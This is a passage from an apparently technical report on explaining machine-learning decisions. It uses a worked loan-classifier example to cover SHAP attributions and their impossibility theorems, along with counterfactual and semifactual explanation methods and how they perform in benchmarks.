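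Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. The tool SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the average score when the features in the set S have Ana's values and the others vary as they do among applicants. The contribution of feature j is

φ(j) = the average of v(S with j added) − v(S) over every order of adding the features,

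where S contains the features added before j. Four features have only 24 orders, but the number grows so fast that SHAP usually has to estimate the result.

For a linear model with independent features, the order does not matter and the formula reduces to weight × (value − average). Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50, a loan of 15, one missed payment and a flag of 0.5, which gives a score of 2.

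| Feature | Weight | Ana's value − average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| Loan | −0.1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Postcode flag | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | | | −4 |

The contributions account for the whole difference between the average score of 2 and Ana's score of −2. They differ from those in the earlier list, where her income added 4 points, because the baseline there was an applicant whose features were all zero.

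The choice of comparison group can hide a feature's effect. If the lender compares Ana only with other people from flagged postcodes, the average flag is 1 and her postcode contributes 0, though it still lowers her score by a point. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that contributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as the choice of comparison group, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

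When features are correlated, users of SHAP must also choose how to vary the remaining features. They can vary them independently of the fixed ones, which may create unrealistic applications, or as they occur among people who share the fixed values. The second method can give a contribution to a feature that the model ignores. For example, if married applicants tend to earn more, learning that someone is married raises their expected score even though the formula does not use marital status. Günther and colleagues note that the first method is easier to estimate and more common in practice. However, the first method makes the contributions depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur.

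### Why a large contribution may not change the decision

A feature's contribution measures how it moved the score away from the average. Whether changing that feature would reverse the decision depends on how far the score is from the threshold and how much further the feature's value can change.

Suppose Ana had asked for 40 thousand instead of 20. Her score would be −4, and the loan would make the largest contribution, at −2.5. Yet reducing the loan to 1 thousand would raise her score only to −0.1. Her income would contribute −1, but raising it to 80 thousand would bring her score to 0, which is enough for approval. A contribution of zero can also be misleading. Someone with one missed payment is average in this respect, so their payment record contributes nothing, but a clean record would add a point to their score.

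American lenders commonly send refused applicants a list of the features that contributed most to the decision. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested lists of up to four features on three lending datasets. For a logistic regression model on one of them, 92.7% of LIME's lists and 77.3% of SHAP's contained no feature that the applicant could change on its own to get approved.

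The attribution methods did not cause all of these failures. Only 41.0% of the refused applicants could have succeeded by changing a single feature. Another 36.8% needed to change several together, and the other 22.2% could not succeed at all, so even a perfect list would have failed 59% of applicants. But among those whom a single change could help, SHAP's lists missed every useful feature for nearly half, and LIME's for about four in five.

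Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by responsiveness, the proportion of permitted changes to a feature that lead to approval. If Ana could move to any other whole value in the allowed ranges, 21 of 60 incomes and two of five missed-payment counts would get her approved. Her responsiveness scores would be 35% for income, 40% for missed payments and zero for the loan and postcode.

### The impossibility theorems

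With the loan classifier's formula, we can work out from a feature's contribution what changing that feature would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can fail completely for more flexible models. The theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a reference input.

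Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any number and any way the output could respond to a feature near the person, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that responds that way and gives the feature that number as its contribution. The contribution alone is therefore not enough to tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the worst case, any test based on the contribution does no better than guessing.

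In a model with one feature, that feature's contribution is the output for this person minus the average output for everybody. Changing the model's outputs for people very different from this person can raise or lower that average, and so change the contribution, even if the outputs for similar people stay the same.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorems do not establish that attributions fail on a typical trained network. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether a feature's contribution could identify the better direction in which to change that feature, and whether it could show if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and methods based on the model's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data,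 but no method did well on images.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and querying the model repeatedly to answer it. With about 20,000 queries, their method can test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features, if the model's output cannot change too steeply. Responsiveness scores follow the same approach, since they come from testing actual changes.

Later work has clarified when attribution can succeed, without overturning the theorems. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. SHAP's results for Ana depend only on the overall average and on applications that share at least one value with hers, and a deep tree can classify all other applications in almost any way. A developer could therefore make an attribution more useful by also disclosing a limit on the model's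 complexity. Günther and colleagues also show that, for methods based on slopes, a guarantee that the explanation changes little for similar inputs can help.

Létoffé and colleagues want to change what the contributions measure. One of their examples has two features that can each be 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it is 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For an input with both features at 1, the first fixes the output by itself, yet SHAP gives it a contribution of 0 and gives the second 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues call this misleading, and it is if the contributions are read as showing which feature fixed the output. But SHAP correctly calculates how much each feature contributes to the output's difference from the average.

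*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) introduced their alternative, which sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. Ana's income and missed payments then receive 5/12 each, and her loan and postcode 1/12 each. SHAP had scored her missed payments twice as high as her income, but the new scores are equal because every sufficient reason must include both features. On 11 datasets, Létoffé and colleagues found "essentially no correlation" between the two methods' rankings of features, but their figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits and 0.84 for a small dataset of irises.

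Rankings can also change when a developer retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that carry nearly the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Equally accurate models may rely mainly on either one, so a ranking faithful to each model must sometimes reverse. They prove that no ranking can be faithful, remain stable and put all such features in order, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the contributions over 25 or more models and reporting a tie where the order is unclear. This gives a steadier account of what the data support, but a single model decides the case of an applicant like Ana, and it may rely heavily on one of the tied features.

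## Producing counterfactual explanations

A list of contributions may not include any change that would have got Ana approved, so a lender that wants to suggest one has to search for it. With amounts in whole thousands, the loan classifier's allowed ranges permit only 29,280 different applications, so a computer could submit them all and keep the approved one closest to Ana's. This brute-force method soon becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Twenty features with ten values each would have 100 billion billion combinations.

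Changing one feature at a time takes much less computation. Ana's application has only 105 such variations, and searching them finds her two earlier counterfactuals (one missed payment, and an income of 60). However, this search misses approvals that need two changes, such as a loan of 10 thousand from an unflagged postcode. Most methods therefore let all the features vary and use a distance measure to guide the search.

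### Minimising a penalty and a distance

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the output the person wants, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the altered one. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes changing the input. The weight λ determines how much extra change is worth making to get closer to the target.

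The search starts from a random altered input. At each step, the computer calculates how a tiny change in each feature would affect the sum, then adjusts the features to reduce the sum. If the sum stops falling while the output is still too far from the target, the computer increases λ and continues. With a neural network, the search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

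To calculate the effect of λ for Ana, suppose the target is a score of 0 and one unit of distance is 20 thousand of income, 10 thousand of loan, one missed payment or half the postcode flag. Changing income then raises her score the most per unit of distance, so the search changes only income.

| λ | Suggested income (thousands) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | −2 |
| 1 | 57.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 59.75 | −0.025 |
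| 100 | 59.975 | −0.0025 |

With the lowest weight, it is better to leave the application unchanged and accept the penalty. Higher weights bring the score closer to 0 but never to it, so the classifier would refuse all four applications. In practice the method stops once the output is within a set tolerance of the target. A lender should therefore aim slightly above the threshold, or round the answer up, and then submit the result to the classifier. Guidotti adds that it is unclear how to choose the tolerance or the starting value of λ.

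### How the distance affects the answer

Measuring the features in different units can change the advice Ana gets. The next table shows the smallest change that brings her score to exactly 0 under four distances. "Straight-line" is ordinary geometric distance, and "sum" adds up the sizes of the changes. The scaled versions first divide each change by the feature's spread, which is how much it typically varies among applicants. Suppose the spreads are 20 for income, 10 for the loan, 1 for missed payments and 0.5 for the flag.

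| Distance | Income | Loan | Missed payments | Postcode flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line, raw units | +0.099 | −0.099 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Straight-line, scaled | +12.8 | −3.2 | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| Sum, raw units | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum, scaled | +20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Assuming the units are pounds, the first suggestion asks Ana to earn £99 more, borrow £99 less, and remove 0.99 of a missed payment and 0.99 of a postcode flag, which nobody could do. Raw units understate the importance of a missed payment relative to £1,000 of income, so the search hardly changes her income. Scaling corrects this, but the second suggestion still includes a third of a missed payment.

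Straight-line distance squares each change, so one large change counts for more than several small ones, and the best counterfactual changes every feature that affects the score. With the sum, the second thousand adds as much distance as the first, so the best counterfactual puts the whole change into whichever feature gains the most points per unit of distance. Sums therefore tend to produce sparse explanations, which change few features. In raw units, one fewer missed payment together with an unflagged postcode ties with two fewer missed payments.

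Ana's counterfactual changes only one feature under either sum, but that feature is her payment record under one and her income under the other. A lender that uses the same distance for every applicant therefore also chooses which features its explanations will mention most often.

Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in their model of law students' grades. They asked what would raise one student's predicted first-year grade to the average. The student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With unscaled straight-line distance, the answer was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaling by the standard deviation changed the answer to 2.9 and 34.1. With a scaled sum of the changes, the grade average stayed the same and only the exam score changed, to 34.9.

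They recommend the scaled sum as a first choice, measuring spread by the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of people's values from the median value, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. But it fails for some yes-or-no features. If fewer than half of the applicants had a flagged postcode, for example, the median absolute deviation of the flag would be 0, and the method would have to divide by zero.

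### Offering several alternatives

A single counterfactual may name the one thing a person cannot change. Running Wachter's search from different starting points can produce several, but nothing in the objective stops them from being nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed a method called DiCE that searches for a whole set at once. For a set of k counterfactuals, it minimises

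average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

As before, the method penalizes counterfactuals that fail to reach the desired decision. It measures diversity by the determinant of a matrix containing the similarity of each pair of counterfactuals, where similarity is 1 / (1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

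By the scaled sum, an income of 60 thousand and one missed payment are 3 units apart, which gives a diversity of 0.94. Incomes of 60 and 61 thousand are only 0.05 apart, which gives 0.09. The first pair gives Ana a real choice, and the method would select it if λ₂ were high enough to make up for the extra distance.

More diverse counterfactuals can lie farther from the original input and take longer to compute. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods by generating up to five counterfactuals per person for a neural network trained on German credit data. DiCE's sets were about four times as spread out as those of the fastest method in the test, but nearly five times as far from the person's original data. DiCE took 438 seconds, while the fastest method took just over one second.

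### Exact search

Rounding can make a counterfactual invalid. The scaled straight-line answer for Ana was an income of 52.8, a loan of 16.8, 2.68 missed payments and a flag of 0.92. Rounding the missed payments to 3 and the flag to 1 gives a score of 5.28 − 1.68 − 3 − 1 = −0.4, so the classifier still refuses the loan.

Integer programming avoids this by treating whole-number features as whole numbers from the start. The developer writes the desired decision and the allowed range of each feature as conditions, then uses a solver to find the closest application that meets them. By the same scaled straight-line distance, that application has an income of 56 and a loan of 16, with Ana's payment record and postcode unchanged. A solver that runs to completion also proves that no closer answer exists, which Wachter's search does not.

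Developers can add conditions to get more answers. By the scaled sum, Ana's best answer is an income of 60. If the developer then requires her income to stay at 40, the next best answers are one missed payment, or a loan of 10 with two missed payments, each with a scaled sum of 2 units. Chris Russell's method for linear classifiers uses such conditions to generate a diverse set of answers.

Exact search requires access to the model's internals, because the developer must translate the whole model into conditions for the solver. This is simple for the loan classifier. For a collection of decision trees, the conditions must state which branch of each tree the input follows. Guidotti traces this approach to work by Cui and colleagues in 2015, two years before Wachter's paper. The solver can take a very long time on large models, and for many kinds of model the problem is provably hard.

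### Starting from real cases

Another approach is to look for counterfactuals among past applicants. The simplest version retrieves the nearest unlike case, the most similar person who received the other decision. The lender's records might contain an approved applicant who matched Ana except for having no missed payments. This shows that such applicants exist, but it overstates what Ana needed, since she would also have been approved with one missed payment.

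Mark Keane and Barry Smyth's method adapts real cases to the person. It first finds pairs of similar past applicants who received different decisions. Suppose Ben was refused a loan, while Fay, who differed from him only in having missed just one payment, got one. Ben is also similar to Ana, so the method copies Fay's number of missed payments into Ana's application. Ana's score is then 0, so the counterfactual is valid. If Fay had instead had Ben's payment record and an income of 50, copying her income would have left Ana's score at −1, and the method would have had to try another pair.

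Ana may also have no realistic way to become like the nearest approved applicant. FACE, a method by Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues, links similar past cases into a network and looks for the shortest route from the person to a case with the desired decision. It prefers routes through regions where cases are common. Each step on the route then resembles the difference between two real, similar people.

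Guidotti concludes that methods using real cases or real feature values naturally guarantee plausibility. This is true when the counterfactual is a complete past case, but less certain when it mixes values from two people, because each value can be common while the combination never occurs.

### Plausible and achievable changes

Methods that invent their altered inputs need a way to keep them realistic. The simplest is to limit each feature to the range seen in the data, but this still permits odd combinations of values. Some methods add a penalty based on an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress inputs and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs inputs like those it was trained on well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the altered input is unusual. Other methods estimate how common inputs are in each region of the data, or penalise inputs that are isolated from their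 neighbours.

A penalty makes implausible counterfactuals less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a large enough reduction in distance can outweigh it. The penalty also tends to move the counterfactual further from the person. *PAR* (2026) compared methods on three datasets and found that more plausible counterfactuals were generally less similar to the person.

A plausible counterfactual may still describe a change that the person cannot make. A record with one missed payment is ordinary, but Ana cannot undo two payments she has already missed. "One missed payment instead of three" therefore explains her refusal but offers little recourse (steps she can take to get a better decision). Developers can let users mark features as fixed, or allow a feature such as age to change in only one direction.

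The result depends heavily on these settings. If Ana's income and payment record are fixed, she can still reach a score of 0 by moving to an unflagged postcode and asking for 10 thousand. If her postcode is fixed too, no permitted loan is small enough, and the method should report that she has no recourse. An auditor would allow changes to features such as age, because the resulting counterfactuals can reveal bias even though nobody can act on them.

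Guidotti points out that these settings treat features separately. A person may be able to move to a certain town or take a certain job, but the job may not exist in that town. None of the methods in his survey accounts for such dependencies between features.

### When one change causes another

Causal recourse accounts for features that change together. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that relate each feature to its causes and to a remainder term for all other influences.

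Suppose people ask for larger loans when they earn more, according to the equation

loan = 0.2 × income + remainder

Guidotti describes a method by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues that would use this equation in three steps:

1. Work out the person's remainder from the actual data. Ana's is 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 12.
2. Change the chosen feature, for example by raising her income to 60.
3. Use the equation to predict the other features. Her loan request becomes 0.2 × 60 + 12 = 24.

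Her score is then 6 − 2.4 − 3 − 1 = −0.4, so the ordinary counterfactual, an income of 60, would be enough only if she also kept her loan request at 20. If the request grew with her income, she would need to earn 65.

Causal effects can also make recourse easier. If every extra 10 thousand in income meant one fewer missed payment on a future application, an income of 50 would reduce Ana's missed payments to two, and her score would be 5 − 2 − 2 − 1 = 0. In an ordinary counterfactual, her income would have to rise by twice as much.

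The method then searches for the action with the lowest cost, counting only the changes the person makes deliberately. A related method by Kentaro Kanamori and colleagues accounts for interactions between features and recommends an order in which to make the changes.

This requires causal knowledge that a lender may not have. In its records, people with higher incomes may miss fewer payments, but perhaps only because losing a job both reduces income and leads to missed payments. In that case, extra income from another source might have a different effect. Artelt and colleagues note that causal models are often unknown in practice, so developers have to estimate them from data or build them with experts. Karimi's method also assumes that each remainder is added to the rest of its equation, as in the example. If the equations are wrong, the advice may be worse than an ordinary counterfactual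 presented with a clear account of what is held constant.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave causal models out because counterfactuals can help people spot mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one recorded value need not affect the others. If the lender had recorded Ana's income wrongly, correcting it would not change the loan she asked for. This is a good reason to leave causal models out when explaining or contesting past decisions, but it does not apply to advice about what to do next.

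### Ranges instead of single values

Minimising distance places a counterfactual on or very near the decision boundary, so if Ana aimed for an income of 60 and reached 59, the classifier would refuse her again. In *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) instead search for a region in which every input receives the desired decision. The most practical version is a box, which gives an interval for each feature, and the person can choose any value in each interval independently of the other features.

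The developer first chooses how far the features may miss their targets. Suppose Ana's income and loan may each be off by 2 thousand, while her payment record and postcode stay fixed. The method alternates between two problems:

1. Find the closest approved application, using the scaled sum. This is an income of 60 and a loan of 20.
2. Find the worst permitted miss. An income of 58 and a loan of 22 gives a score of −0.4, so the box around the first answer contains refusals.
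3. Find the closest application that gets approved both as it stands and after that miss. This is an income of 64 and a loan of 20.
4. Look for the worst miss again. An income of 62 and a loan of 22 scores exactly 0, so every application in the box succeeds and the search ends.

The explanation becomes "We would have approved you with an income between 62 and 66 thousand and a loan between 18 and 22 thousand." A wider margin requires a larger change. If both features could be off by 5 thousand, Ana would have to aim for an income of 70 thousand.

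Maragno and colleagues prove that their procedure finishes for decision trees, collections of trees and neural networks, though it may take many more rounds for these models. The method gives ranges only for numerical features and keeps categories fixed. It guarantees the decision only for the current model, so retraining could invalidate the advice.

The upper limit of a range can mislead people. In an example from Maragno and colleagues, an applicant would succeed with a salary "anywhere between 50,000\$ and 54,200\$", which might suggest that a higher salary would lead to refusal. The loan classifier would approve Ana at any income above 62 with a loan of up to 22. The limit of 66 comes from the size of the box, so a lender that knows this should say "at least 62". Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval explanations with users in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*,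 and the results appear later in this report.

### What the methods need and how they perform

Ahmed and colleagues compared 27 methods on four datasets. The table gives their results for a neural network that predicts who will default on credit, using 20 columns of data per person. Each method searched for counterfactuals for up to 50 people with an unfavourable prediction. Distances are straight-line, measured after scaling.

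Growing Spheres tries random inputs at increasing distances from the original input until the decision changes. C-CHVAE trains a network to generate realistic inputs and searches among them. PROPLACE is a constraint-based method designed to produce counterfactuals that stay valid if the model changes.

| Method | Access to the model | Data | Success | Columns changed | Distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
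| Wachter | Internals | Enough to scale the distance | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 38 s |
| DiCE | Internals | Enough to scale the distance | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 349 s |
| PROPLACE | Internals | Training cases | 100% | 6.2 | 0.65 | 91 s |
| FACE | Queries | Past cases | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 1.2 s |
| C-CHVAE | Queries | Enough to train a generator | 100% | 11.9 | 2.11 | 0.8 s |
| Growing Spheres | Queries | None | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 5.6 s |

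Wachter's method produces the counterfactuals closest to the person's original data, but it fails for three people in ten. Its average distance is probably too low, because the averages appear to exclude people for whom a method failed, who may be the furthest from the decision boundary. DiCE is the slowest of the six methods but takes only about seven seconds per person, a delay that would be annoying on a website but wouldn't matter for an explanation sent by letter.

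The type of model affects these results as much as the method does. On a linear model trained on the same data, Wachter's method succeeded every time and took less than a second. On data about reoffending, one method went from 100% success with a linear model to 0% with a neural network, and another fell to 38%. A method's success on a model like the lender's is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a more complicated one. Ahmed and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and tuning could change how the methods rank.

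In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and likewise found that no method was best overall. CADEX produced the closest counterfactuals, while C-CHVAE was among the most reliable and plausible. DiCE changed the fewest features, but the comparison left out some methods that changed fewer than two columns on average in Ahmed and colleagues' credit test. In Guidotti's earlier benchmark, methods based on real cases usually gave the best compromise but were not outstanding in any one respect.

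Furman and colleagues also tested methods that look for one change that works for everyone. "Earn 20 thousand more" would work for Ana and Ben, but not for an applicant with a score of −3. AReS, which looks for fixed changes like this, succeeded for only 17% of people on an income dataset. GLOBE-CE succeeded for nearly everyone by keeping the direction of the change the same but letting its size vary, so that Ben would need 10 thousand more and Ana 20 thousand.

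## Producing semifactual explanations

A search for a semifactual has the opposite aim to a search for a counterfactual. It moves one feature, the key feature, as far as possible without changing the decision, while keeping the rest of the input plausible and similar to the original.

Each of Ana's features can serve as the key feature. For each one, the table shows the most favourable whole value at which the classifier would still refuse her.

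| Key feature | Ana's value | Best value that still leads to refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 59 | −0.1 |
| Loan | 20 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Postcode flag | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The values for income and missed payments stop just short of the decision boundary, since an income of 60 thousand or only one missed payment would have got Ana approved. The loan stops at 1 thousand because the lender offers nothing smaller. From "Even if you had asked for 1 thousand", Ana can therefore conclude that no change to the loan alone could have helped. "Even if you had earned 59 thousand" is just as true but could badly mislead her, because another thousand would have been enough.

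Ana's counterfactuals don't tell her whether it is worth applying again for a smaller loan. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) point out that a semifactual can show people where their effort would be wasted, and suggest adding a counterfactual to show what would work.

The search also needs a direction. A method that only maximises distance from 20 thousand would choose the unsurprising request for 40 thousand over the request for 1 thousand, because 40 is further from 20.

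Under the lender's formula, a refusal at 1 thousand implies a refusal at every larger amount. In *Even-if Explanations*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2025) warn that other classifiers may switch back and forth between decisions as more features change. For example, the earlier classifier that approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes would refuse an applicant who ticked neither, and would still refuse them if they had ticked both. This semifactual hides the fact that ticking one box would have led to approval.

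### Choosing a past case

The earliest methods searched stored cases for semifactuals. Doyle and colleagues retrieved similar cases with the same decision and ranked them by how convincing their differences were. According to Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey, the values used for this ranking had to be set by hand for each feature and class, and Doyle's group had to revise them halfway through one of its user tests. Later methods rely on the data instead of hand-set values.

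Suppose the lender's records contain the following people. Ben, Carl and Fay have appeared before, while Dan and Eve are new.

| Applicant | Income | Loan | Missed payments | Postcode flag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 20 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Ben | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Carl | 40 | 35 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Dan | 39 | 20 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Eve | 40 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Fay (approved) | 40 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

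Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham's 2009 method fits a simple formula to the cases around Ana to estimate how likely each one is to be refused. It then picks the refused case closest to the boundary. If the formula matched the lender's weights, the method would pick Dan.

KLEOR, the method of Cummins and Bridge, starts from the nearest unlike case, which is Fay. Its simplest version picks the refused applicant most similar to Fay, and this is again Dan. The resulting explanation is awkward: "Even if you had missed only one payment and earned 1 thousand less, we would have refused you." It combines an improvement with a setback, so Ana cannot tell that the improvement alone would have been enough for approval.

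A second version of KLEOR requires the semifactual to be more similar to Ana than Fay is. This rules out Dan, who differs from Ana by the same two missed payments as Fay and also has a different income, so the method picks Ben. A third version picks the case that lies between Ana and Fay on the most features, which is also Ben.

Most Distant Neighbour, which Aryal and Keane introduced as a simple benchmark, ignores the approved cases. It gives each refused case the score

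(number of features that match Ana's) / (number of features) + (difference on the key feature) / (largest such difference among the refused cases)

The method calculates the second term separately for cases above and below Ana's value. Eve matches Ana on three of four features and has the smallest loan, so she scores 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. No other case scores above 1.5. The explanation is "Even if you had asked for only 2 thousand, we would have refused you", which is close to the extreme case. But the formula treats both directions alike, so a refused applicant who matched Ana except for a loan of 40 thousand would also score 1.75.

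In Aryal and Keane's first tests, this method found the most distant cases, but on three of the seven datasets every case it found differed from the original in more than three features. They later changed the formula to penalise each additional difference more heavily.

### Building a new image

The records may not contain a suitable case, especially for images, so PIECE creates one by replacing features that would be unusual in another class. Kenny and Keane count a value as unusual if its probability is below 5% among training images that the network assigns to the other class. PIECE replaces the least probable values first and stops just short of the decision boundary.

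Kenny and Keane tested PIECE on 60 images of handwritten digits. Its semifactuals differed more from the originals than those of two other methods, partly because those methods were designed to make minimal edits and stop just before the boundary. By some measures, PIECE's semifactuals became less plausible as it changed more features.

Researchers have adapted PIECE to tabular data, but its steps can be too large when there are few features. Suppose approved applicants typically have one missed payment, and Ana's most unusual value is her three missed payments. PIECE would first consider replacing the three with one, but that would get her approved, so it would stop before changing anything.

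### People who already have a good outcome

People who have been refused mostly learn from a semifactual what would not have helped. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, argue that semifactuals are more useful to people who have received the decision they wanted. Suppose Gail has an income of 60 thousand, a loan of 20 thousand, one missed payment and a flagged postcode, and the classifier approves her with a score of 2. She might like to know that it would have approved her even if she had asked for 40 thousand.

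Kenny and Huang's method, S-GEN, looks for changes with a large "gain", meaning the benefit to the person. Gain can be negative, and someone has to define it for each person, since one borrower may want more money and another may want to work fewer hours. For a set of semifactuals, S-GEN maximises

average of (plausibility × gain) + γ × diversity

where γ sets the importance of offering different options. Multiplying gain by plausibility stops a large but unrealistic gain from scoring well.

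S-GEN also requires robustness, which means inputs close to the semifactual should receive the same decision. A loan of 40 thousand would bring Gail's score to exactly 0, so she would lose the approval if her income fell even slightly. If her income and loan could each be off by 2 thousand, the lender could safely suggest a loan of at most 36 thousand.

Gain can include the knock-on effects of a change, whereas the cost of a counterfactual usually includes only the person's deliberate changes. If nothing else changed, Gail's income could fall to 40 thousand. If her loan request fell with her income according to the earlier equation, her income could fall to 35 thousand and her loan request to 15 thousand, which again gives a score of 0. S-GEN has one version for models with known causal equations and another that needs only training data and the classifier's decisions.

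In tests on three datasets without causal equations, S-GEN had the best average gain, plausibility, robustness and diversity. With causal equations, 87% of its semifactuals were robust, compared with 54% and 7% for two adapted counterfactual methods. However, the tests measured gain as distance from the original input, and several competing methods were designed to keep that distance small. Kenny and Huang note that banks have little incentive to offer these explanations, because a customer who takes less favourable terms is often a safer one.

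### When a classifier declines to decide

Some classifiers give no label when their prediction is too uncertain. Artelt and Hammer give the example of an email filter that passes doubtful messages to a security team instead of labelling them as phishing or harmless. A semifactual can describe a change to the input that would still have left the prediction too uncertain.

Suppose the lender sends every application with a score between −0.5 and 0.5 to a loan officer. Dan's score is −0.1, so an officer would review his application. Even with an income of 44 thousand, his score would be 0.4 and an officer would still review it. Artelt and Hammer require the altered input to be at least as certain as the original, which makes the explanation more convincing. Their method also favours large changes to few features. To produce several explanations, it penalises reusing features from earlier ones.

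Artelt and Hammer tested the method by adding noise to a random 30% of the features, then explaining the cases that a classifier had decided before the noise but declined to decide after it. The semifactuals were valid in most tests, but for one type of classifier, only 40% and 49% were valid on two of the four datasets. The semifactuals rarely changed the noisy features, which Artelt and Hammer take as a sign that semifactuals identify features that did not cause the uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because each semifactual changed only about one feature, so most of the noisy features would have stayed unchanged anyway. The method also doesn't check whether the semifactuals are plausible.

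### Informative semifactuals

Aryal and Keane's 2026 method, Informative Semi-Factuals (ISF), adds a second, "hidden" feature to a semifactual to show what else was responsible for the decision. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and receives a loan of $20,000. He learns from the explanation that he could have borrowed $65,000 because his credit score is fair.

The method works in five steps:

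1. Choose a key feature. Search for inputs that change it as much as possible (the first objective) while keeping the total change to the other features as small as possible (the second).
2. Keep only inputs that receive the same decision and are plausible. An input counts as plausible if the logarithm of its estimated probability density is within 1.5 standard deviations of the average for the data.
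3. Draw a straight path from the original input to each candidate, and calculate every feature's contribution to the decision at ten points along it.
4. Choose the candidate for which the key feature's contribution falls most consistently. The hidden feature is the one whose contribution rises most consistently along the same path.
5. Repeat this with every other feature as the key feature, and choose the result with the most consistent fall.

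The search uses an evolutionary algorithm. It returns a set of candidates in which none is better than another on both objectives, so the method uses the contributions to choose between them.

Aryal and Keane call the combination of a falling key feature and a rising hidden feature a "seesaw". A hidden feature can rise while its value stays the same, because its effect may depend on the changing feature. To show this for Ana, we count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, and compare her with the average applicant from the section on factual explanations, whose score is 2. SHAP then divides responsibility for the refusal as follows.

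| Feature | Contribution with a loan of 20 | Contribution with a loan of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.08 | −0.17 |
| Income | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Postcode flag | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Missed payments | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With a loan of 20 thousand, Ana's payment record and any one of her other values are enough to turn the average applicant's approval into a refusal. A loan of 1 thousand counts in her favour, so the refusal then depends on her income, payment record and postcode together. The contributions of income and postcode rise equally, and either could be the hidden feature. But "because of your income" would leave out her payment record, which still contributes the most. Under Darwiche and Hirth's stricter use of "because", the explanation would include all three.

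ISF uses a different version of SHAP, which separates a feature's own effect from its interactions with others. By that measure, the contributions of income and postcode fall along with the loan, so Ana's case would not show a seesaw. Aryal and Keane also define a trend as the total change in a contribution along the path, but measure it with Kendall's tau, which reflects how consistently the contribution moves in one direction. A tiny but steady rise can therefore score higher than a large, uneven one.

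Before building ISF, Aryal and Keane looked for the seesaw in the best semifactuals from eight earlier methods and found it in 9,175 of 10,300 (89%). This suggests that the pattern is common, but it would be stronger evidence if they had also measured how often the seesaw appears in arbitrary changes that leave the decision in place, since in a dataset with 20 features there is a good chance that at least one will rise.

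Aryal and Keane then compared ISF with the best result from the earlier methods for each of about 38,000 inputs from five datasets. On four of the datasets, nearly all of ISF's semifactuals showed the seesaw, but the method selects for it, so the other results are better evidence of quality. ISF changed fewer features on all five datasets, and its semifactuals were less likely to resemble the opposite class. On most datasets they were further from the original and more plausible. The method is slow when there are many features.

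### Whether counterfactuals are good guides

KLEOR and PIECE use the opposite class to find a semifactual, while Most Distant Neighbour and S-GEN do not. In *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, Aryal and Keane (2024) tested four methods of each type on seven datasets and found that using counterfactuals as guides did not determine which methods did best.

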